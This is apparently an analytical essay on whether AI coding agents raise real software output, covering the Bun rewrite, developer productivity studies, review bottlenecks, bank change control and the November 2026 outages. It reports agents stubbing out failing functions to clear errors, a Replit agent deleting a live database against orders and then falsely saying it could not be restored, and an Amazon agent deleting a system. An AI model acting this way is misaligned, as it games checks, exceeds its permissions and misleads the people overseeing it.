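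None of the code ran at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents. Some agents replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors without fixing anything, until Sumner changed the instructions. The agents then worked on the tests, and in two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

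The tests still missed some faults that the old version did not have. Sumner lists 19 of these known regressions, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program updated a list inside a check that always ran. The equivalent check in Rust runs only in the version that developers use for debugging, so the update stopped happening in the finished product.

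Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year, and that in practice nobody would have done it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the estimate isn't neutral. But the rewrite is in use, since Willison found it inside an ordinary installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime gradually, accepting the new code in 128 batches and releasing updates throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The company advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, given what the engineer's teammates did, and notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

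Rebuilding a video game's source code from the finished program allows an even stricter check. Hobbyists compile their version and compare its machine instructions with the original's. If the two are identical, the rebuilt code is right in every detail that affects how the game runs. Volunteer teams have spent years on single games this way. The work suits an agent well because the comparison shows exactly which instructions still differ after each attempt.

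In all these projects the agents had an existing program to compare their work with, which largely removes the difficulty of writing a specification. The essay *What's in a codebase?* calls the code the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% chance of completing easy-to-check tasks that would take people years to decades, if the tasks weren't too difficult and needed few new ideas. The tasks they could complete 90% of the time would be much shorter, closer to hours or days of human work.

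No one seems to have measured this horizon directly. Multiplying METR's work week by 20 gives 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and multiplying it by 100 gives two years. So for the forecast to be right, the gap must have grown well beyond 20, as Greenblatt expected. However, METR's newer tasks are different enough that the old multiple may not apply.

The Bun rewrite, at three person-years, shows that agents can finish tasks of the predicted size. Companies publicise the rewrites that work and keep quiet about the ones they abandon, so this example can't establish that agents would succeed half the time. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. The lower end of the forecast looks about right for rewrites with good tests and some supervision, but there is little evidence yet for the upper end.

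### Long tasks, or many short ones?

One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that tasks like these may be easy more because they divide well than because a computer can check them. METR makes a similar distinction when it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. As a different measure, the commenter proposed imagining an unlimited supply of programmers, each of whom works on the project for a fixed time and then leaves for good, and asking how long each would need to stay for the project to get finished.

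For a rewrite, a few days per newcomer might be enough. A newcomer could pick one failing test, run the old program to see the correct behaviour, fix the new one, and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. By this measure, the horizon for the large projects would be days or a week instead of months or years. Many newcomers working this way would also leave mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and their code would be hard to maintain, which is roughly what Greenblatt found.

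The Bun rewrite fits this description well, since 64 agents could split 16,000 compiler errors among them. The parts that couldn't be split needed a plan first. For example, where code had circular dependencies, one workflow had to decide where each piece should go before another could move it.

Greenblatt largely accepted the point, but replied that even a short horizon of this kind could have large effects if someone can apply enough labour. Division and checking are also hard to separate, because sixty-four agents can work on one program only if there is a quick way to detect when one has broken another's work. These projects used tests for that. Still, if the tasks are easy mainly because they can be divided, success at them is weaker evidence of how soon AI will manage a project that one mind has to understand as a whole.

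### Work that has no original to copy

Some software is hard to build by fixing one failure at a time. Greenblatt's examples include distributed systems, in which several computers share a job. Suppose two servers sell seats for the same flight, and both see that the last seat is free before either sells it, so both sell it. The fault depends on timing, so a test might pass 999 times and fail once, and adding a delay in one place can move the problem elsewhere. The solution is to design the system so that only one server can ever sell a given seat, and someone has to think of that before dividing up the work.

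The hard part of making a new product is deciding what to build. An agent can write its own tests, but they will contain the same misunderstandings as its code. Greenblatt found that agents often chose poor priorities and treated their work as finished too early, and that a person who barely knew the project could spot many of their mistakes. Greenblatt thought 15 minutes of human advice a day would probably help a lot, though the agents weren't very good at using it.

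Models showed the same weakness in other tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Earlier, METR had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue (METR, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

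Greenblatt thinks models' judgement is improving too, but substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. One possible reason is that judgement comes mostly from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Training on automatic scores may improve judgement only in the fields where those scores exist. If so, a model could become extremely good at rewriting programs without getting much better at choosing which program to write.

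## Does more code mean more software in use?

Developers who use AI agents write many times more code than before, but they release only about 30% more software, and people don't seem to use new apps any more than they did. The most likely reason releases have grown less than code is that people still have to check, combine and release what the AI writes. That limit would disappear if AI did those steps too, as it has started to do at some companies.

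### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A developer there saves a set of related changes as a *commit*, then proposes adding one or more commits to the project through a *pull request*, which colleagues can review and then merge. The project's developers periodically package the current version for users as a *release*.

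The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents take on a task alone and return a pull request. Developers tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect by including work they would have done anyway. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active on the same date one year earlier, and compared how their activity changed. They used the previous year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

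The table shows the rounded changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier activity.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
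| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates, partly from different people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they can't issue a release themselves. The headline 180% rise in commits therefore covers three tools, while the 30% rise in releases covers two. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

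Developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, so some of the effect could come from a burst of enthusiasm. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the effect of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents. The figures for releases are less reliable, because the analysis had to leave out most developers in the sample, who had no releases before adoption, and because the results varied widely by tool. Releases rose 29% for users of Claude Code but barely changed for users of OpenAI's Codex and of GitHub's interactive agent.

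The percentages are also averages across developers, not increases in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so the total rose by less than the averages suggest.

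### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. New iPhone apps numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, then climbed to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been declining for years, then recovered a little, from 42,000 a month to 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

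Use was measurable in every store except SourceForge, through ratings on the App Store and downloads on the other two. The total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18% to 31%.

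The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before, so that even good new ones mostly take users from each other. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart because they had no direct measure of quality. They also had no data on the software that companies write for their own use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies still have many manual processes that software could take over, while phone apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention. Flat app use is therefore weak evidence about business software.

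*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendars. As in hobbyist and public projects, AI made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

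### Why more code runs into a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with work done at that stage, such as reviewing. How much extra code helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. When *σ* is close to zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so extra taxis are useless without extra drivers. When *σ* is well above 1, more of one input can largely replace the other.

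Take a single stage that combines code with review. Suppose that the amount of code grows by a factor *A* while the amount of review stays the same. Output then grows by the factor

*G* = [*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of code in the result: at the starting point, 1% more code gives about *θ*% more output.

With *σ* = 0.25, *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is 0.5 and AI writes ten times as much code, *A*^*ρ* is 0.001 and the bracket comes to 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.26, so ten times as much code yields 26% more output. With unlimited code, *A*^*ρ* shrinks to zero, and output reaches a ceiling of

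(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)) = 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

which is again 26%. Merely doubling the code would already have given 21%. The ceiling depends heavily on *σ*. With the same *θ*, unlimited code would double output at *σ* = 0.5 and multiply it by eight at *σ* = 0.75, and from *σ* = 1 upwards there is no ceiling at all.

Demirer and colleagues estimated *σ* and *θ* from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code and leaves every later stage to people. The best fit has *σ* at about 0.25 and *θ* at about 0.75, with both the same at every stage. Given a 228% increase in lines of code, the model predicts about 9% more releases, close to the 10% they measured. This is a loose test, since they chose two numbers to fit five results, and they call the model highly stylised.

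With the fitted values applied to all five later stages, the model predicts that even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%, but interactive agents raised them by 20%. If the model is roughly right, these agents must already be helping with some of the later stages. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion because files, commits and pull requests rose far more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

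The ceiling also assumes that people do a fixed amount of work at the later stages. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, and once code is unlimited, output is proportional to the work done at those later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a summary of earlier studies that put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. If coding took no time and developers spread the saved time over the rest of their work, their output could rise by a factor of between 1.1 (1/0.91) and 2.6 (1/0.39).

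Automating the later stages would have a much larger effect. In the one-stage example, ten times as much code with ten times as much review gives ten times the output, instead of 26% more. In this model, a stage is fully automated only if nobody has to check the AI's work there. If AI fully automated every stage, the ceiling would disappear, and the cost of computing and the demand for software would set the limit. If people still did even one stage themselves, some ceiling would remain. The same reasoning applies to research, where running experiments can be the slow stage.

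### How one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where much of the reviewing did move to AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study followed 802 developers, who opened 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over roughly the last nine months of the study, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

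AI probably caused only part of the doubling. When the researchers compared developers who had adopted the tools with colleagues in the same month, they cautiously estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that engineers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was much smaller in the company's older code.

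Across the company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less closely. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments.

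Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise. That is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out a slow one, because some faults take months to appear and developers often fix a fault without reverting the change that caused it. The company also had close to ideal conditions, with generous budgets and a lot of new code. The researchers counted pull requests, an intermediate step between writing code and putting software into use, and they don't know how much the extra code achieved for customers. Their result is therefore compatible with the much smaller rise in releases on GitHub.

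Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tracked whether pull requests to public projects from December 2024 to July 2025 were reverted within 90 days of being merged. Developers reverted 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, compared with 11.5% of those written by people. The rate for another agent, Devin, was 14.5%, and the rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the rate for people. Developers may give agents easier or better-defined tasks, so these rates don't show that the agents would match people on the same work. They do suggest that popular projects kept most of the agents' merged code for at least three months.

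### Can AI take over deciding and delivering?

In their June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone will not remove the remaining limits. They say the slow parts of software work are deciding what to build, checking the result and answering for it, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. They expect AI to take over more kinds of decisions but still leave some for people, because once any company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives an advantage and people move on to harder ones. They also argue that society can keep people accountable through law and shared norms even if AI becomes able to work alone. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the heavy lifting.

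The computer scientist Fred Brooks made a similar argument 40 years ago in his essay *No Silver Bullet*. He distinguished two kinds of complexity in software. *Accidental complexity* comes from the limits of current tools, such as clumsy programming languages, and *essential complexity* comes from the difficulty of working out exactly what the software should do. Brooks argued that new technology, including AI, reduces only the accidental kind and so would not make programmers ten times as productive. If essential work takes more than a tenth of the effort, removing everything else can't give a tenfold gain.

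The rewrite of Bun took 11 days instead of an estimated three person-years. Brooks's distinction would lead us to expect a gain of far more than ten times here, because the old program had already settled what the new one should do and nearly all the remaining work was accidental. For new products, somebody still has to do the essential work of deciding what the software should do, and current models are not good at it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, often wrote incomplete specifications for bug fixes.

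That is a limit of today's models, though, and it may not last. Brooks's distinction doesn't rule out a system that helps with essential complexity, for instance by interviewing customers, building several versions and watching which one they keep using. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for human checking is that today's AI is too unreliable for critical code to ship before someone has fully tested and understood it. A more reliable model would weaken that reason. The argument from accountability would still hold, because it concerns what people should insist on rather than what AI can do.

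Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer thinks AI can clear many of the later bottlenecks, as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. That exception is large, because such knowledge is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by understanding.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. Most interviewees used coding agents in this work. They reported that as code became easier to write, requirements, coordination, review and deployment took up more of their attention, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Agents also produced code faster than people could understand it. One emerging response is for a team to keep the specifications and tests and have AI rebuild the code from them when needed,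 instead of trying to understand all of it. This removes some of the need for human understanding, but only if the specifications and tests cover what matters. Lyu and colleagues found that teams sometimes trusted a test simply because it existed.

### Who still has to review?

The programmer Armin Ronacher argued in February 2026 that the review of pull requests can't really be automated. He reasoned that if a machine writes the code, it should also put the code through the toughest machine review available before anyone sees it, so the only review left is human. This fairly describes a project whose owner wants a person to look at every change, but it gives no reason why every owner must want that.

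Some developers have largely stopped having other people review their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Among pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about 80% were reviewed by someone other than the author. For developers who ran fleets of AI agents, the share was below 30%. But other people had reviewed only about half of these developers' pull requests even in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects which developers choose to run fleets.

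The ceiling in Demirer's model therefore applies to some software much more than to other software. A bank whose rules require a person to approve each change will keep that stage however good the models become, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone won't remove the limit there. The owner of a small project can drop human review at any time and accept the faults the AI reviewer misses. Those faults may be few in a rewrite with thorough tests, and many in a new product whose requirements nobody has written down. Where no rule requires human review, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is a prediction about what owners will choose. The company that He and colleagues studied chose to let AI do more of the reviewing within months of setting its target.

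Faster review wouldn't solve the problem in the app stores, however, because those apps had already passed every stage of production and most still found hardly any users. Software that an organisation writes for itself, such as a company's billing system or an AI lab's training code, doesn't have to win customers and can have an effect as soon as its owner runs it.

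## How do permissions, change control and old systems limit software?

An AI agent can write a new rule for a bank's payment system in an afternoon, but the bank may take weeks to put it into use. Some of the delay comes from the bank's restrictions on who may read, change and approve the code, which a more capable model doesn't remove by itself. Some comes from faults that appear only on the live system. Old code makes both problems worse, because often nobody knows everything it does.

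### One change, from code to live use

Suppose the bank wants to hold any first payment above £5,000 to a new recipient until a member of staff has looked at it. The rule is a few lines of code. *Change control* is the set of approvals, tests and schedules that an organisation requires before anyone alters software in use. The new rule would go through roughly these steps.

| Step | What holds it up | Kind of limit | Does better AI loosen it? |
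|---|---|---|---|
| Read the existing code | The bank restricts access, and suppliers may keep their own code secret | Organisational, or legal where a contract applies | Barely |
| Alter the code | Only certain accounts may do so | Organisational | No, the owner has to grant access |
| Approve the change | The author can't approve it alone | Organisational, often with legal pressure behind it | Partly: AI can do the checking, but the bank and its regulator decide whether that counts |
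| Test the change | The test system differs from the live one, and privacy law restricts the use of customers' records | Technical and legal | Yes, through better tests and realistic invented data |
| Release it in stages | Some faults take time to appear | Technical | Partly |
| Roll it back if it fails | Restoring the old code doesn't undo what the new code did | Technical and legal | A little, by catching the fault sooner |

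The first two steps depend on *least privilege*, the principle that each user or program gets only the access it needs. The program that prints bank statements can read balances but can't move money. An engineer can propose a change to the payment code but can't install it. The system checks each request against the permissions of the account that sent it, so a brilliant model gets no more access than a poor one using the same account. Unless a model breaks in, somebody has to grant it access.

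Approval usually involves *separation of duties*, which means no single person can write, approve and install the same change. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to maintain effective controls over financial reporting. The Act doesn't mention programmers, but auditors commonly look for this separation, so a bank can't easily drop it.

A second AI agent could approve changes, but it might share the first one's blind spots. If one change in 100 contains a serious fault and an independent reviewer misses one fault in ten, one change in 1,000 goes live with a serious fault. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code and therefore misses half of the faults, that rises to one change in 200. Separation of duties also protects against fraud, since a criminal would have to corrupt two people, but a document with hidden instructions that fools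 one copy of a model will probably fool the other. Using models from different companies would help with both problems, though they may still share some weaknesses.

Human review limits software output, as it does in other fields, and some teams now use it selectively. Two software developers writing for the publisher O'Reilly say the Claude Code team has AI check style and look for bugs first, then sends anything involving security or legal risk to human experts.

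### Testing on the live system

In a staged release, the bank switches the new rule on for a small share of payments and watches for faults. Suppose it handles 10 million payments a day and starts with 1% of them, or 100,000. A fault that affects one payment in 10,000 will affect about ten payments on the first day. A fault that affects one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing that day, and one that depends on the year-end rush can't appear until December.

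*The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) argues that production engineering lacks the quick, easy scoring that made AI good at writing code. A change that is safe on a quiet day can be disastrous when part of the system is already down. Each attempt needs a real system, real traffic and real time, and a realistic simulation would have to reproduce every way the system can partly fail. Beckett regards staged release as the best substitute so far, because it lets engineers compare customers who have the change with customers who don't. Some smaller tasks, such as forecasting capacity or comparing two sets of permissions, already have answers that a computer can check.

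Beckett considers the gap structural, but its size probably varies by company. A large internet company that releases thousands of changes a day could use the results of its staged releases to score an AI system in training. A bank that changes its payment system a few times a month has far fewer results to learn from.

If the release goes wrong, the bank can roll back to the previous version. It might switch off the new rule in seconds, but it can't restore a house purchase that fell through because the rule held up the deposit.

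Rolling back new code can even make things worse. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The new orders carried a marker that the eighth server's old code treated as an instruction to run a trading function the firm had stopped using years earlier. Staff responded by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running the old function too. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, Knight did not have a second technician check the installation. A simple program could have checked in seconds that all eight servers held the same code, so organisations could reduce some of the risk in releasing software by automating such checks, without any advance in AI.

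### Why organisations give agents wide access

Least privilege is inconvenient because an agent with narrow access stops whenever it needs another file or database, and someone has to grant it. An agent that handles customers' complaints is more useful if it can read their records, search the logs, change the code and install the fix, but together those permissions give it more access than most of the bank's engineers have.

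Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had partly switched from approving each step to watching the work. These figures are for programmers working on their own computers, and banks may be much stricter.

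Wide access has already led to accidents. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours the previous December, after it chose to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Amazon called this user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected. That explanation also supports least privilege, since an account that couldn't delete the system would have prevented the outage.

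People make the same kind of mistake. Beckett describes how an Amazon engineer mistyped part of a command in 2017 and removed far more servers than intended from a storage service that many websites use. Those servers supported two other parts of the service, and restarting those parts took hours because nobody had done it at that scale for years. Amazon later changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and can't leave fewer than a safe minimum running. A limit like this works whether a person or an agent gives the command, so an organisation can allow more access with less risk.

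### Old code that nobody fully understands

A *legacy system* is old software still in use that is hard to understand, test or replace. Many are written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Reuters reported in 2017 that 43% of banking systems were built on COBOL and that 95% of cash-machine transactions relied on it. It also reported that 220 billion lines of COBOL were in use, but a 2022 survey for Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, estimated around 800 billion, which suggests that nobody has a good count. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, picked out 11 critical old government systems and found that eight used outdated programming languages.

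Replacing such systems is expensive even when it works. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and more than A$1 billion replacing its central banking software. When the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new system in April 2018, the data arrived correctly but the system failed in live use, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. The failure cost TSB about £330 million. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million and also fined its former chief information officer.

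Old code is hard to replace partly because it contains decisions that nobody wrote down. For example, an account holding £1,234.56 at 3.5% annual interest earns 11.84p a day. Unless the programmer asks for rounding, COBOL cuts off the extra digits, so a program that stores whole pence pays 11p. A new program that rounds to the nearest penny would pay 12p. Across 10 million accounts, about half of which would round up, the difference is about £50,000 a day. Either method could be right, depending on what the bank promised its customers decades ago.

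*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience, points out that a team may leave faulty code alone because the last three attempts to change it all went badly. An agent that reads only the code can't see that history. The essay adds that requirements such as speed and accessibility often go unrecorded because experienced staff already know them.

The 11-day rewrite of Bun was easier to check because Bun came with thorough tests and a developer could run it on an ordinary computer. A bank's old payment program may have few tests, and it depends on other old programs that run before and after it each night. The bank could record a year of real transactions, run them through the old and new versions and investigate every difference, which is much less work with AI. But the recording would contain only what happened that year, and someone would still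 have to decide which differences are mistakes.

AI has produced useful but more modest results on old bank code. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that an internal tool at Morgan Stanley, built on OpenAI's models, had gone through nine million lines of old code that year and saved developers 280,000 hours by the bank's estimate, or roughly 150 years of full-time work. The tool turned code in languages such as COBOL into plain English descriptions, so it helped most with understanding the old code. Developers still had to write the replacement from those descriptions, and the bank had to take it through change control.

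### The outages of November 2026

Organisations can shorten these steps when they are in a hurry. Many were in a hurry in 2026, because AI was finding flaws in their software faster than they could fix them. Between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures hit large companies and US government agencies. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) took these as a sign that the rush to patch was itself causing failures.

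The official explanations support this only in part. According to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), the government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

| | What failed | Stated cause | Did officials or the company blame security patching? |
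|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and other office services | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix | No, and Microsoft did not immediately give the purpose of the fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications and radar feeds | A fault during the replacement of network equipment | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some transactions, which arrived late | A software bug that affected internal hardware | No |
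| Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled routine maintenance | Yes, the director of national intelligence did |

The director, Jay Clayton, said that patches for flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, had left some systems unable to restart, and that this had happened at the NSA. So officials tied one of the five failures to the rush. Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage.

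Patching more often can cause more failures even if each patch is as reliable as before. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, and each restarts properly after a patch 99.9% of the time. Each round of patching then causes about ten failures, which adds up to about 120 a year with monthly rounds and 520 with weekly rounds. Skipping tests to save time would raise those numbers, but waiting gives attackers longer to use the unpatched flaws.

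Microsoft's failure is a better example of the limits of staged release. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the company introduced the defect in July with a fix for the gateway servers that direct its network traffic. The fix passed a staged release and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used only older, weaker hardware, which was less prone to it.

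Then Teams moved its traffic onto the same servers as email while nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service and American use was reaching its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) described this combination as within normal operating limits. Some servers froze, and the network sent their traffic to the others. Each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic when 14% are missing (1/0.86), and twice as much when half are missing. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours, and many that engineers restarted froze again as soon as traffic returned. Three months of live use had not exposed the defect, but a heavy load test on newer hardware might have. AI could help write and run more such tests.

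The FAA's failure began with an attempt to replace old equipment. *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (Funk and Freking, 2026) reports that a contractor, L3Harris, had just installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed 25-year-old routers elsewhere. The trouble spread to 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, and the government stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights by the FAA's count, though not all because of the stop.

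More than two weeks later, the organisations involved still disagreed about the cause. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. The head of the FAA blamed a bad installation combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). L3Harris has asked the maker for a software change as the lasting fix. An AI model might write that change quickly, but the companies and the FAA would still have to agree on what went wrong and test the change on the network.

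Meanwhile, the FAA stopped installing the new routers and went back to the old ones. Democrats on a Senate committee believed that only 400 of more than 3,600 new routers were in place. Failures like this help old systems survive, because replacing them carries an immediate risk that leaving them alone doesn't. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames the outages on decades of underinvestment and technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make software harder to change. That explanation fits the FAA well but Microsoft less well, because Microsoft's defect came from a recent fix.

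### The labour cost of patching

Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help with patching, alongside 3,000 staff in the same area. The contractors were working through flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos and other AI models, according to *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026). They were still there in October, according to an interview with chief executive Brian Moynihan quoted in *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (Slashdot, 2026).

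AI had sped up the search for flaws, but people still had to do much of the remaining work. For each patch, a bank has to find every machine that runs the affected software, check that other programs still work with the new version, choose a time to restart and confirm that everything is running again.

According to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), Moynihan put the quarter's cost at a "couple hundred million plus" dollars, but this included an unspecified amount for work on money-laundering controls. If each of the thousand contractors worked 500 hours in the quarter at $150 an hour, they would have cost $75 million, so they may account for well under half of the total. Moynihan expects the cost to fall over time. Much of the work is repetitive and has a checkable result, such as whether a server restarted and passed its tests, so AI agents could probably do a good part of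 it if the bank gave them access.

### Which limits will last?

Permission and approval rules are choices. A bank could let an agent write, approve and install a payment rule tonight if its regulator allowed it. Greater reliability would make that more attractive, but regulators may still want a person they can hold responsible, however rarely the software fails. After TSB's failure, they could fine the executive responsible.

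AI can reduce the problem of unwritten knowledge. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* suggests that agents may eventually read a company's entire code history and internal messages, and that cheap rewriting could make technical debt much less important. Beckett notes that companies increasingly record the calls and chats in which engineers deal with failures. New companies can also write things down from the start, and may outcompete older ones as a result. But a new bank would still need a licence and would have to connect to other banks' old systems.

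Other limits would remain for any AI. Records of past payments don't include events that have never happened, and rolling back a program can't undo everything it did outside the computer. Someone must also have the authority to decide what the payment system should do, even if they delegate that decision to an AI. For a small payment rule, these limits might add only a few days of cautious release. A bank now takes weeks, probably mostly because of approvals, schedules and poorly understood code, which its managers and regulators can change.

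## How much depends on a few shared pieces of software?

Most programs consist largely of code their owners did not write, and much of it comes from a small number of shared pieces of software. A change to one of these can reach thousands of organisations within hours. Past cases suggest that this makes it fairly easy to disrupt many organisations at once, but that controlling chosen ones is much harder.

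### How one change spreads

A *dependency* is software, often written by strangers, that another program needs in order to run. A bank's website might need a web toolkit, which needs a library for handling dates. The toolkit is a direct dependency of the website, and the date library is an indirect one that the bank's programmers may never have heard of.

Developers publish such pieces, called packages, on *registries* such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. Suppose the author of the date library publishes version 2.4.1. The toolkit's settings specify "version 2.4 or later", so the next time the bank builds its website, an automatic installer downloads 2.4.1. If the new version contains a mistake or malicious code, the bank now runs it, though nobody there decided to install it. The bank's change control may let this update through even if it holds up a five-line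 payment rule for weeks.

Developers can prevent this with a lock file, which sets the exact version of every dependency until someone updates the file. But it also keeps out bug fixes until then. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 PyPI packages and found that 4,655 require a version of another package with a known vulnerability, and another 141,044 allow one.

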